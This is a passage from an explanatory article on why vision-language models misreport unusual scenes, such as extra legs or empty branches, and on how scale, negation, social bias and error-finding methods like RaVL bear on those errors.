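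They are probably right that the model's expectations play a large part, but the classifier may make the encoder look better than it is. The classifier was trained on 5,598 labelled pictures for this one task, so it could learn to use faint signals that the model does not use. Some of these signals might not come from the legs, since adding a leg to a picture can leave other traces. The model also did poorly on rectangles, where no familiar animal could bias its answers, so some of its errors must come from weak counting.

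Another experiment suggests that expectations are only part of the problem. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini labelled examples of an ordinary and an altered animal, told it that the labels were correct, and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers with the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. So o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number but still usually miscounted the legs. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. Moondream, a much smaller model specially trained to locate each thing it counts, answered correctly for 74.36% of the altered animals without this help.

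### An impossible bird and an empty branch

Three-legged birds and close-ups of bare branches are probably both rare in training pictures. In both cases, the rest of the picture looks familiar and can lead a model to the wrong answer.

But three-legged birds are rare in the world too, and a language model's training text is full of evidence that birds have two legs. Suppose the odds before seeing the image are 10,000 to 1 in favour of two legs, and the image features are 100 times as likely if the bird has three. The odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of two. This expectation is useful in ordinary photographs, where an apparent third leg is more likely to be a twig or part of another bird.

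The expectation of a bird on a branch should be much weaker. Bare branches are common, and people write about them, particularly when describing winter. A language model can therefore learn from text that many branches have no birds, even if its picture collection shows few examples. That knowledge might correct the encoder's bias instead of adding to it.

The mistakes are also opposites, since the models fail to report the bird's third leg but would report a bird that isn't on the branch. Noticing whether there is a bird should also be easier than counting its legs, so we can't infer much from the 1% accuracy about how models would do with bare branches. It does show that models can get perfect results on ordinary pictures and still fail almost completely on unusual ones.

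### "A branch with no bird"

A model that recognises birds and branches may still have trouble with the phrase "a branch with no bird", because its meaning depends on the word "no". Kamath and colleagues tested a similar skill by cropping photographs to show a single object and writing four captions for each, such as "a photo of a banana that is not yellow". Three captions denied a property the object had, and one denied a property it lacked. For a ripe banana, the choices might be "not yellow", "not curved", "not smooth" and "not blue", of which only "not blue" is right.

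The test had 800 questions, and the researchers removed ambiguous properties such as "large" by hand.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP, five sizes, trained on English captions | 11.5–13.2% |
| CLIP, with translated captions added | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 24.2% |
| *Guessing* | *25%* |
| LLaVA-1.5, two sizes | 28.4–33.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.9% |
| Molmo, two versions | 38.4–41.3% |
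| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.1% |
| o1 | 64.7% |
| *People* | *100%* |

CLIP did much worse than guessing because it tends to ignore "not". When it does, it chooses the property that best fits the banana, such as "yellow" or "curved", so it is wrong nearly every time it recognises the properties correctly. GPT-4o's low score is more surprising, since it scored 91.5% on positions and 95.0% on whether a picture showed the time before or after an event.

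The test covers only missing properties, but the same mistake could easily occur with missing objects such as birds. For example, a model might have to match a photograph of a snowy branch to one of two captions, "a branch with no snow" or "a branch with no bird". A model that ignores "no" would probably choose the first caption, because the photograph shows snow but no bird.

A model that ignores "no" could also learn the wrong thing from a caption meant to help. Someone might caption a photo of a bare branch "a branch with no bird" to teach the model to tell branches from birds. Training on this pair would instead strengthen the connection between a bare branch and the word "bird". The caption "a bare branch" avoids this problem.

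The test by Kamath and colleagues measures how well a model handles descriptions of something missing. A model can fail it and still correctly answer "no" when asked "Is there a bird in this picture?" about a bare branch, because that question doesn't require the model to interpret a negation.

### How far the scores apply to newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the leading models of 2026 would do. Progress among the older models was uneven. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72% across the seven kinds of picture, compared with 20.25% for o4-mini. GPT-5 scored 84.72% on altered chess positions but only 4.76% on animals with an extra leg. Grok-4 scored 17.71% overall and 2.56% on the animals.

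Hosseini and colleagues included the more recent Qwen 3.5 in the bird and branch tests described earlier. Its result is only weak evidence of context dependence, and it doesn't show how other new models would perform.

Anyone who repeats these tests should use new pictures, because Vo and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues have both published their data, and newer models may have trained on it. A model that had learned the answers for these 23 birds could score well and still miss the extra leg on a different bird.

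## Do larger datasets and larger models remove the error?

A larger collection contains more examples of rare sights. If one pair in a million shows a bare branch and has the word "branch" in its caption, a collection of 400 million pairs has 400 such pairs, and a collection of 100 billion has 100,000. Their share is the same, but a model trained on the whole of the larger collection gets 250 times as many examples.

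Longer training can also correct an error, even if the share of rare examples stays the same. The earlier two-weight model, trained on 999 pictures of a bird on a branch and one of a bare branch, soon reaches a weight of 0.5 for each feature. If every step then applies a tenth of the average correction, the branch's weight falls to 0.25 after about 14,000 steps and to about 0.0005 after 140,000. A larger model might also learn more from each rare example, though the two-weight model can't show that.

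Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, studied the effect of training on 100 billion examples. Scores on many common tests, which centre on Western subjects, had more or less stopped improving at that size. Scores on tasks about cultural diversity improved more, which the researchers attribute to the rare concepts in such a large collection. Performance in languages with little training data also improved. Filtering with CLIP usually raises test scores, but it could make the data less culturally diverse.

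However, local festivals and bare branches are rare in the data for different reasons. People photograph festivals and name them in captions, so a big enough collection will include them. But people rarely mention that a branch has no bird on it, so even a big collection may have few captions that say so.

The blog post *Why Vision-Language Models Continue to Suffer from the Blind Parrot Syndrome* attributes much of the recent progress to better language models, but suggests that scale could still help vision. As language models grew, they gained abilities that many researchers had expected to require special designs. Vision may still lack either enough scale or the right training task, such as predicting the next frames of a video. This is speculation, but it fits the bird example, because a video of a bird flying away also shows the empty branch, which people rarely photograph.

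### Do bigger collections have the same gaps?

Kamath and colleagues argue that the gaps will persist because caption writers' habits don't change as a collection grows. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. The researchers counted how often various concepts appear in four collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs. The collections' builders had gathered and filtered their data differently, yet the counts were strongly correlated between collections, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. Collecting more pairs from the web therefore tends to produce more of the same mix. The counts were for single concepts, though, and combinations could vary more.

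Combinations also far outnumber concepts. The 21,718 words that Qu and Xie took from LAION-400M's captions can form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion groups of three. Doubling the number of words would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. Qu and Xie conclude that a collection with enough examples of every combination would be too expensive to build.

But a model may not need every combination. With 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 backgrounds, there are a million combinations. If the model represents each combination as an exact sum of its parts, the proof by Uselis and colleagues mentioned earlier requires only 2,000 of them. So a model could still learn the parts even though there are too many combinations to memorise.

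The effect of a larger collection depends heavily on which combinations it adds. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, had three possible values each. Each value appeared with only one value of the other property, so all the squares might be red, for instance. Even when the researchers supplied up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy was 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

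The failure is unsurprising because the extra pictures, like more photographs of birds on branches, gave the classifiers no way to tell the properties apart. More variety did help. Classifiers trained on over three-quarters of the possible combinations were more than 90% accurate on the rest for most of the datasets, while those trained on less than a tenth did no better than guessing.

Training on large collections gave CLIP only part of the ability to handle new combinations of properties. Uselis and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read two properties from the features of CLIP and other existing models. The classifier handled new combinations better than a network trained from scratch, but it still improved as they trained it on a wider variety of combinations.

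### How many more examples does a concept need?

In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues gave an influential estimate of how slowly extra examples help. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted the training pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained each one. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples multiplied by a given factor:

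accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples).

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. If b is 5 percentage points, ten times as many examples add 5 points, and adding 20 points takes 10,000 times as many examples. If bare branches followed the same rule, going from 400 examples to 100,000 would add about 12 points.

The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and when they used artificial pictures and captions. However, they compared different concepts instead of adding examples of one concept, so common concepts may have scored better partly because they are easier to recognise. The collections were also small by current standards, with at most 400 million picture-caption pairs.

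Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Among the higher-capacity models, though, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose.

Rare combinations are a different problem from rare concepts. A collection can have millions of pictures of birds and millions of branches, yet hardly ever show a close-up of a branch alone.

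### Thirty-two versions of CLIP

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale makes up for information that captions leave out. They used 32 models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The models came in five sizes and were trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion LAION pairs. Some were also trained for longer, processing 3 billion to 34 billion pairs in total, counting repeats.

| Test | Error as model size and training increase |
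|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | Falls steeply |
| Counting | Falls slowly |
| Negation | Barely falls, and stays near 87% |
| Position | Does not fall |
| Time | Does not fall |

The trends were similar when the researchers looked at model size and data size separately. They estimate that reaching human accuracy on counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing power, and that negation would take an impossible amount. In an invented example of an error that barely falls, ten times as much computing power reduces it from 87% to 86%. If each further tenfold increase reduced the error by the same proportion, halving it would take about 60 tenfold increases.

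One reason may be that captions usually mention a position or a count only after describing the most noticeable things in the picture. Kamath and colleagues point out that CLIP can then match the caption to its picture without using the extra detail. Training on more captions of this kind would do little to make the model use it.

Captions from other languages didn't solve the problem either. Kamath and colleagues tested a model whose training data included captions translated into English. On position, counting and time, it did worse than a model of the same size trained on English captions, and on negation it did only slightly better. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same kinds of information. One model is limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the counting pictures came from LAION, which gave the English model an advantage.

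Using a larger language model gave mixed results. Kamath and colleagues compared the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. The larger version was much better at position, scoring 61.7% against 37.6%, but it was hardly better at counting or time and was worse at negation.

The experiment doesn't show which of these curves errors on the bare branch would follow. Negation hardly improved, but a model can notice that a branch is bare without understanding the word "no". Errors on ImageNet fell steeply, but ImageNet doesn't test for false detection. No known study has measured how false detection changes with scale. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that scaling trends are hypotheses and could break down at much larger sizes.

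### Do larger image encoders help with unusual pairs?

Qu and Xie repeated their GenPairs test, which uses pictures of common and uncommon pairs of things, on four CLIP models of increasing size. All four were trained on LAION-400M, so this tested model size, not data size. Qu and Xie also trained a version of LLaVA with each of the four image encoders. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between high-PMI and low-PMI examples.

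| Test | Smallest encoder | Largest encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, objects in GenPairs | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA, open-ended VQAv2 questions | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA, yes-or-no VQAv2 questions | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA questions | 16.1 | 15.3 |

The gap was smaller with the largest encoder than with the smallest in every test, but never by more than two points. LLaVA's gap didn't shrink with every increase in encoder size.

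A larger model can make fewer mistakes even if the gap remains. A model that scores 60% on common pairs and 46% on rare ones has the same 14-point gap as one that scores 98% and 84%, but the first gets 54% of the rare pairs wrong and the second only 16%. The table shows that larger encoders still do better on common pairs than on rare ones, but not how often they get the rare ones wrong.

### Objects that CLIP had never seen together

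Wiedemer and colleagues present the best evidence that a model can learn objects separately and recombine them. They listed 945 nouns from the captions in two standard collections of captioned photographs. For each CLIP model, they kept the examples whose objects had each occurred in that model's training data, but never all together. The model then had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. It succeeded if the right one was among its ten best matches.

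As mentioned earlier, CLIP coped well with these new combinations, and its success depended mainly on how often each object had appeared in training. For two objects that appeared f₁ and f₂ times, the researchers predicted its success from the geometric mean:

average frequency = √(f₁ × f₂).

This average depends heavily on the rarer object. Suppose a collection has a million pictures of birds and 100 of accordions, giving an average of 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of birds would raise it only to about 10,004, but adding 900 of accordions would raise it to about 31,600, even if no picture showed a bird with an accordion.

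If this holds generally, the number of possible combinations is much less of a problem. A larger collection would help by adding examples of each object, even if it still lacked many combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects appear, which could improve results without more data.

The test is fairly lenient, though. For a caption about a bird on a bicycle, a model might succeed by ignoring the bird and finding the few photographs with bicycles. A combination also counted as new if its full set of objects never appeared together in the training data, so a photograph of a bird, a branch and a bicycle could count as new even if the training data had thousands of birds on branches.

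A combination can also count as new just because captions left out one of the objects. When the model searched for photographs, 17–44% of the examples counted as new, compared with 89–98% when it searched for captions. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently.

The results of Wiedemer and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Qu and Xie, who found that unusual pairs lower accuracy, but differences between the tests could explain this. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs of plausible scenes and accepted any of ten matches, while Qu and Xie's GenPairs uses generated pictures of odd scenes and requires CLIP to name one object out of 1,000. CLIP may recombine familiar objects well enough to find a photograph but still be less reliable when the scene is strange.

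### What a language model can fill in

A question-answering model can sometimes make up for a missing label with knowledge from text. Xu and colleagues tested this with 17,336 photographs of 1,216 categories, such as parrots and koalas. They connected an image encoder trained only on pictures to a language model trained only on text. They then trained only the projector between the two, using questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?"

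In the strictest version, no training question used any of the 53 broader categories, such as "bird" or "animal". The researchers then asked about those categories with new pictures. They scored the "yes" and "no" answers separately from 0 to 100, accounting for both wrong answers and missed ones, and averaged the two scores.

To see whether the pictures mattered, they also trained models on shuffled labels. In one version, they swapped names within a category, so pictures of penguins were labeled "crow". In the other, they swapped names across categories, so "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks. These results are for the largest language model, which had 8 billion parameters.

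| Training labels | Score on the withheld categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Swapped within a category | 79.8 |
| Swapped across categories | 50.0 |
| *Always giving the more common answer* | *39.2* |

The model could recognise birds without training on any pictures labelled "bird". A rule that every crow is a bird can't explain this alone, since that kind of rule would have worked for the kayaks too. The pictures in a category also had to resemble one another. Knowledge from text was essential as well, because in tests with smaller language models, scores were close to chance when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one.

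This could help with reporting bias. If a collection labels its pictures "white oak" and "silver birch", a model might still learn to answer questions about trees. But Xu and colleagues withheld only a word, and the model still saw plenty of birds under other names. Their result doesn't show that a language model can make up for missing photographs of bare branches. A branch is also part of an oak rather than a kind of oak, so the model would need a different sort of knowledge.

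The study also offers little evidence that size alone is enough. The 8-billion-parameter model depended on visual similarity just as the smaller ones did. Xu and colleagues also hoped to test positions by training a model on "below" and asking it about "above", but their models failed to learn the training task. They note that larger models might behave differently.

### What can the scores of closed models show?

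Some closed models do well on tests that CLIP fails. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position and 97.0% on time, but much lower on negation. These results show that a model can learn at least some of what captions usually leave out.

o1's results don't show that scale reduces the error. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training data, which may include captions that annotators wrote to describe positions and events, or questions much like those in the test. o1 also reasons before it answers, which CLIP can't do. Without knowing the model's size and data, outside researchers can't place it on a curve like the one for OpenCLIP.

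Some skills don't seem to require a very large model. Qwen2-VL, with about 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3% on position, slightly above o1. Its developers haven't fully disclosed its training data either, so its success could come from better data or a better training method.

A model could get every question on the position test right and still report a bird on an empty branch. Each picture in that test shows two household objects, and the model has to choose the caption that describes their arrangement correctly.

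## How does this differ from social bias?

A model might label a bare branch "bird", and label a woman in a white coat "nurse" although her badge reads "doctor". It could make both mistakes because certain things usually appear together in its training pictures. If it mislabels female doctors as nurses more often than it does male doctors, it also shows social bias.

| | Bird and branch | Social bias |
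|---|---|---|
| Is it about people? | No | Yes, though the picture may not show any |
| Do testers know what to check? | Rarely, since a model could confuse any two things | Partly, since they can start with gender, race and other known groups |
| What settles the right answer? | Usually a look at the picture | Often a judgement about fairness |
| Who is harmed? | People who rely on the answer | The group concerned, including people who never use the model |
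| Who has reason to complain? | A user who notices the mistake | Anyone in the group, or an organisation acting for it |

Testers looking for social bias already know much of what to check. Anti-discrimination laws name characteristics such as sex and race, and earlier researchers have compiled lists of words to test. There is no such list for objects, and there are far too many pairs to check one by one. The lists for people still have gaps, though. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) point out in *Bridging the Digital Divide* that researchers have studied race and gender much more than income.

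The two problems also differ in who can complain. A woman whom a model wrongly calls a nurse can object, and other women can report the same experience. An error about a branch misdescribes no person, so a complaint has to come from a user who compares the answer with the picture.

### Gender in LAION-400M

Co-occurrence in the training data can lead to both kinds of error. Qu and Xie found that it predicts how well CLIP recognises objects. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used the same collection to look for a similar link with gender.

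An object detector drew 276,824,258 boxes around apparent people in the pictures. The researchers dropped the smallest boxes, which left about 200 million. Three question-answering models labelled the perceived gender of the people in a sample of the boxes. The researchers trained a classifier on the labels the models agreed on, and it labelled the rest. They labelled perceived race or ethnicity in much the same way.

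About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. When a caption contained one of 63 words related to crime, the picture was 57% more likely to show men than pictures in the collection overall. The increase was 51% for people perceived as Black and 206% for people perceived as Middle Eastern. In automatically written descriptions, the topics most closely associated with Middle Eastern men, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), included weapons and the military. Those for white women included flowers and pregnancy.

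To find out whether such patterns carry over to models, the researchers took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it and kept the pictures that showed only women or only men. The share showing women was their measure of bias in the data. If "sailor" came with 100 pictures of women and 900 of men, for example, the share would be 10%. Their measure of bias in CLIP was

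(average score with pictures of women − average score with pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the scores,

where each score compares a picture with the word.

Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict CLIP's gender bias from the gender bias in its training data. The line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation, depending on which pictures of people they used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, the figures were 64% and 63%. They summarise these results as 60–70%.

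The 60–70% figure shows how well the data predict which words lean towards women or men, and by how much compared with other words. It doesn't mean that the data caused 60–70% of the bias. If CLIP's bias for every word were exactly twice the bias in the data, the line would predict 100% of the variation, even though the model had doubled the bias.

The classifier may also have affected the result. When people checked 648 of its labels, they found that it sometimes used clothing to assign a gender to someone who was mostly hidden. This dependence on context could make the data look more stereotyped than they are. But the check found no cases where the classifier confused men with women, so this probably explains only a small part of the correlation.

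The study is good evidence that co-occurrence matters for gender, but a causal test would require retraining CLIP on altered data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures connected the words with people who weren't white. Gaps in a collection can therefore also make a bias harder to measure.

### Does liking yellow make someone a bus driver?

Language models trained on text can make similar errors without any pictures. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it answered "school bus driver". They call this *semantic leakage*, meaning that an irrelevant word in a prompt influences the answer too much.

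They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control prompt, such as "He works as a", that left out the irrelevant word. They then measured which of the two answers was closer in meaning to that word, here "yellow". Without leakage, each answer would be closer about half the time. In the 13 models they tested, the answer to the full prompt was closer 61–86% of the time, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

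Gonen and colleagues suspect that many known social biases are examples of the same tendency. If a model completes "She works at the hospital as a" with "nurse" but uses "doctor" when the sentence starts with "He", the word "she" has leaked into the answer. Blevins told Beeker in an interview for *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information* that social biases are cases of leakage with a higher impact, because they have negative consequences, and that the underlying mechanism is "likely the same".

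The idea is plausible, but showing that models leak colours and animals doesn't prove it. The evidence would be stronger if the models with the most leakage also had the most gender bias, or if training that reduced one also reduced the other.

Some of the leakage may also be a reasonable response to an odd prompt. Under Grice's maxim of relevance, writers don't normally mention that someone likes yellow just before giving his job unless the two are connected, so a person asked to complete the sentence might well think of a school bus too.

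### When an accurate correlation is unfair

Models learn social biases and associations between objects through the same mechanism, but these associations can enter the data for different reasons. Birds perch on branches whether or not anyone photographs them. Nursing has a high proportion of women partly because of unequal access to other professions and expectations about what women should do. Stereotypes also influence which people editors choose to illustrate a story, and the people pictured often have little say in that choice. Girrbach and colleagues note that the link between Middle Eastern men and weapons may reflect real conditions, but it still portrays the region mainly as a place of armed conflict.

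Data that matched the world more closely would usually be an improvement for birds and branches, but even a perfect match might not be enough for people. Suppose nine in ten nurses are women, both in a country and in a collection of pictures. A model that used gender to tell nurses from doctors would often be right, but its mistakes would mostly harm women who were doctors. If employers used it to search for candidates, it could also help keep the proportions as they were.

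People also disagree about what a fair model would do. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) describes several competing definitions. Under *statistical parity*, a model should give a positive answer equally often for each group. Under *equalized odds*, no group should receive a disproportionate share of false positives or false negatives.

Suppose 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men in a set of photographs are doctors. A model that identifies every doctor correctly satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors, but it violates statistical parity because it labels 10% of the women and 30% of the men as doctors. More information about the photographs wouldn't settle which definition to use.

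Labels for social attributes can be a matter of judgement. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label perceived gender and race, their agreement was 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers conclude that perceived race is largely subjective. By contrast, two people would rarely disagree about whether a well-lit branch had a bird on it.

### Household objects in poor homes

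The distinction is less clear when a model recognises objects better in some people's homes than in others. DeVries and colleagues tested six image-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world, labelled with each family's income. They used pictures of 117 kinds of item and counted an answer as correct if any of a system's first five labels matched. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for items from families with less than $50 a month than for items from those with more than $3,500.

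All six systems gave "food" as their first label for a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home. For soap in a British home, several offered "sink" or "faucet", so they had recognised its surroundings. DeVries and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gap in accuracy. Objects such as dish soap look different from place to place, and some objects appear in unfamiliar settings, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Recognising a toothbrush only in a bathroom is a clear example of context dependence. The researchers based this explanation on looking at examples, though, and did not measure how much each reason contributed.

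Nwatu and colleagues found large gaps in CLIP as well. They had it search Dollar Street for each kind of item and counted how many of the right pictures it found. For toilet paper, it found 86.5% of the pictures from the richest quarter of the collection and 7.3% of those from the poorest.

Some of these failures are debatable. Dollar Street sometimes labels a thing by its use, so its pictures labelled "toilet paper" include grass, leaves, newspaper and water. CLIP is arguably right not to call a leaf toilet paper, and Nwatu and colleagues say they would expect it to do poorly on such pictures. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives separate labels for what a thing is and what people use it for. A straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" becomes a "straw mat" and an "object used for sleeping". Whether a search for beds should return the mat depends on whether the user wants a type of furniture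 or a place where people sleep.

The problem is still a social bias even when no people are in the picture, because a product that uses these systems would work less well for poorer families. The error may occur because the training data lacks pictures of toothbrushes in bare rooms, but income determines who is most likely to encounter it. The error can therefore belong in both columns of the earlier table.

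### Do tests of gender bias measure gender?

Objects and backgrounds can also distort tests for social bias. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of photographs used in these tests. They trained a simple classifier to guess a person's gender from a list of the objects in each photograph. It was right 71–81% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50% for random guessing.

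A model that responds differently to men and women might therefore be responding to a tennis racket or a kitchen. To investigate, the researchers asked question-answering models things like "Can this person become a teacher?" and measured bias as

share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women.

They then changed the pictures slightly and measured the bias again. Covering 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's result by an average of 20.1%. Slightly blurring the background changed another model's result by 175%. For CLIP models, which they tested with image searches, the largest change from a slight blur was 43%. Changing the lighting usually made little difference. On one collection, covering objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased.

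The percentages can make a small change look large. If the original difference between men and women was 1 percentage point, an increase to 2.75 points would be a change of 175%. Black rectangles also make a picture look strange, so a model may react to them even if the hidden objects have nothing to do with gender. The changes in ranking are still a good reason not to choose a model because of a small difference in its bias score. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each score along with how much it changes when the pictures are changed.

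Treating answers that depend on objects or backgrounds as something other than gender bias makes sense if the aim is to find out how a model responds to gender itself. But if a model rated people in kitchens as less suitable for a job, and the available photographs showed more women than men in kitchens, its ratings would still put women at a disadvantage. Whether to count this as gender bias depends on whether the aim is to explain the model's behaviour or to judge its effects.

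### Trees without roots

A picture can also leave something out without containing a mistake. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) presents four pictures of trees made with GPT-4o. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), Haghighi first asked for a picture of a tree and got a trunk with spreading branches, but not the roots she had imagined. When she added that she was from Iran, she got a tree in a desert with stereotypical Iranian patterns, still without roots. Roots appeared only when her prompt began "everything in the world is connected".

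Selection bias probably explains the missing roots, because roots are usually underground and don't appear in photographs of trees. But a picture of a tree without roots isn't wrong in the way that labeling a bare branch "bird" is. Haghighi and colleagues object that such pictures encourage the idea that a tree is a separate object instead of part of a network of roots and fungi. They distinguish questions of *values*, such as whether a model treats groups fairly, from questions of *ontology*, which concern what people consider real or possible.

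Four pictures can illustrate this concern but can't show how often image generators leave out roots. The study is mainly about text. The researchers asked each of four chatbots 14 questions, once each, and also examined a system of simulated characters. All four chatbots at first defined humans as biological individuals, and Bard described them as interconnected beings only after a question about non-Western philosophies. The researchers conclude that other views can be present in the training data but rarely appear in answers, so adding data might not be enough.

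The rootless tree shows that answers can be contested even when a picture has no people in it. The example doesn't fit the definition of social bias well unless the pictures consistently favour one group's idea of a tree over another's.

### Searching for burned redwoods

Mistakes about nature can still do harm. Ecologists want to search large photo collections for details that the labels don't mention, such as injuries, behaviour or signs of fire. *INQUIRE* (Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models can do this, using five million photographs from iNaturalist and 250 search requests from experts and ecology papers. Annotators labelled about 33,000 of the photographs as correct results. *Ecologists find computer vision models' blind spots in retrieving wildlife images* (Shipps, 2024) reports that this took them 180 hours.

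The researchers scored each search from 0 to 100, with higher scores when correct photographs came early in the first 50 results. The highest-scoring matching model in their main comparison averaged 34.2. Having GPT-4o re-sort the first 100 results from a slightly weaker model raised that model's score from 33.3 to 43.7. Even perfect re-sorting would have raised it only to 65.6, because many correct photographs weren't among those 100.

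One request was for "redwood trees with fire scars", and Shipps reports that the results sometimes included trees without any marks. This looks like a false detection, in which the tree alone is enough for the model to report the scar, but there are several other possible explanations:

- The model may have matched "redwood trees" and largely ignored the rest of the request.
- It may not know what a fire scar looks like, or the scar may be too small in most pictures for it to detect.
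- There may be too few correct photographs to fill the results. If a collection has only 30 and the search returns 50, at least 20 must be wrong.

A shortage of pictures of unmarked redwoods seems an unlikely cause, since people surely photograph plenty of them. The other results weakly suggest trouble with fine detail. When GPT-4o re-sorted pictures, it averaged 75.4 on requests about an animal's or plant's surroundings, such as "bird caught in a net", but only 44.3 on requests to identify species. The test doesn't isolate the cause for any single request.

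The harm doesn't depend on the cause. Suppose an ecologist receives 200 pictures of supposedly burned redwoods, but 60 of the trees have no burn marks. Counting all 200 would overstate the number of burned trees by 43%. If most of the mistakes came from one forest, they could also make fire damage there look worse than it was. Vendrow and colleagues warn of unintended harm if people base conservation assessments on inaccurate models. A poor decision could affect species or communities, and the people affected would probably never know that an image search had contributed to it.

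Checking the pictures by hand would remove the unmarked trees, but it wouldn't recover the burned ones that the search had missed.

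## How can such errors be found and reduced?

Anyone who suspects that a model confuses birds with branches can test it on pictures of bare branches. Confusions that nobody suspects are harder to find, because there are far too many pairs of things to test. Researchers can narrow the search by looking for gaps in the training data. They can also collect pictures that a model gets wrong and work out what those pictures have in common.

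### Counting words and objects

The search that takes the least computation uses only the captions. When Qu and Xie calculated PMI for LAION-400M, they added one to every pair's count, so even pairs that never occurred had a value. To turn the pairs into test pictures, they kept only nouns and adjectives for the accessories and had a language model discard words that are hard to picture, such as "success". This produced pairs of things that could appear in a picture together but rarely share a caption.

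Finding images of branches without birds takes a different search, because the two may seldom appear apart. It would make more sense to start with word pairs that have high pointwise mutual information (PMI) and count the captions that mention one word without the other. Even then, "a robin on a branch" would count as a branch without a bird unless someone had grouped robins with birds.

Counting objects in the pictures avoids relying on what caption writers chose to mention. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) describes labelling a large web collection this way. The researchers assembled a vocabulary of nearly 19,000 things, used one program to tag each picture, and used an object detector to draw a box around each tagged thing it could find. The tagging program gave one photograph the names of more than 30 kinds of snake on a loose setting and left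 many more pictures untagged on a strict one, so the researchers chose a setting in between. They report that extremely rare things are underrepresented in the final labels.

The tagging program and the detector also learned from collections that people made, so they could have the same gaps. If they mistakenly detected birds on bare branches, the count would miss the pictures of branches without birds that the search was meant to find.

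### Pictures that differ in one object

A gap in the data doesn't prove that a model has learned anything wrong. To check, researchers can compare the model's output for two pictures that differ in only one object, such as a branch with a bird on it and the same branch without the bird. If the output mentions a bird for both pictures, the branch alone was enough to cause the error.

Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, made a rough version of this comparison by masking part of a photograph. They took pictures from Waterbirds and from a collection of celebrity portraits, covered the bird or the hair, and gave CLIP what was left. For each bird picture, they calculated

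score for "waterbird" − score for "landbird",

once for the background alone and once for the whole picture. In a sample of 1,500 pictures from the two collections, the two results tended to rise and fall together. In some cases, the background alone scored highly for the wrong label.

Some correlation was bound to appear because the whole picture includes the background. Both labels also name birds, so CLIP had no option for a missing bird.

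### How RaVL finds a false link

Comparing pairs of pictures works only if someone already knows which object to remove. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that looks for the object automatically. The method is meant for models that match images with text and have been fine-tuned on a small, specialised collection, where false links are more likely. In the paper's example, nearly all the butterflies in the collection are on flowers. The model may then miss butterflies without flowers and mistake other animals on flowers for butterflies.

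The search for the false link has four steps:

1. The model labels a set of test pictures whose correct labels are known. A program divides each picture into regions, such as the butterfly and the flower, and the image encoder gives each region its own embedding.
2. The program groups regions with similar embeddings. One group might contain all the flowers, and nobody has to name it in advance.
3. For each group, the program looks for labels that the model gets wrong more often when a region from the group is present. In each of these mislabelled pictures, it finds the region that best matches the wrong label. The share of the mistakes in which that region belongs to the group is the group's influence score. Groups that score below 0.25 for every label drop out.
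4. The program ranks the remaining groups by how much their presence changes the model's accuracy.

For the ranking, it calculates a gap for each label,

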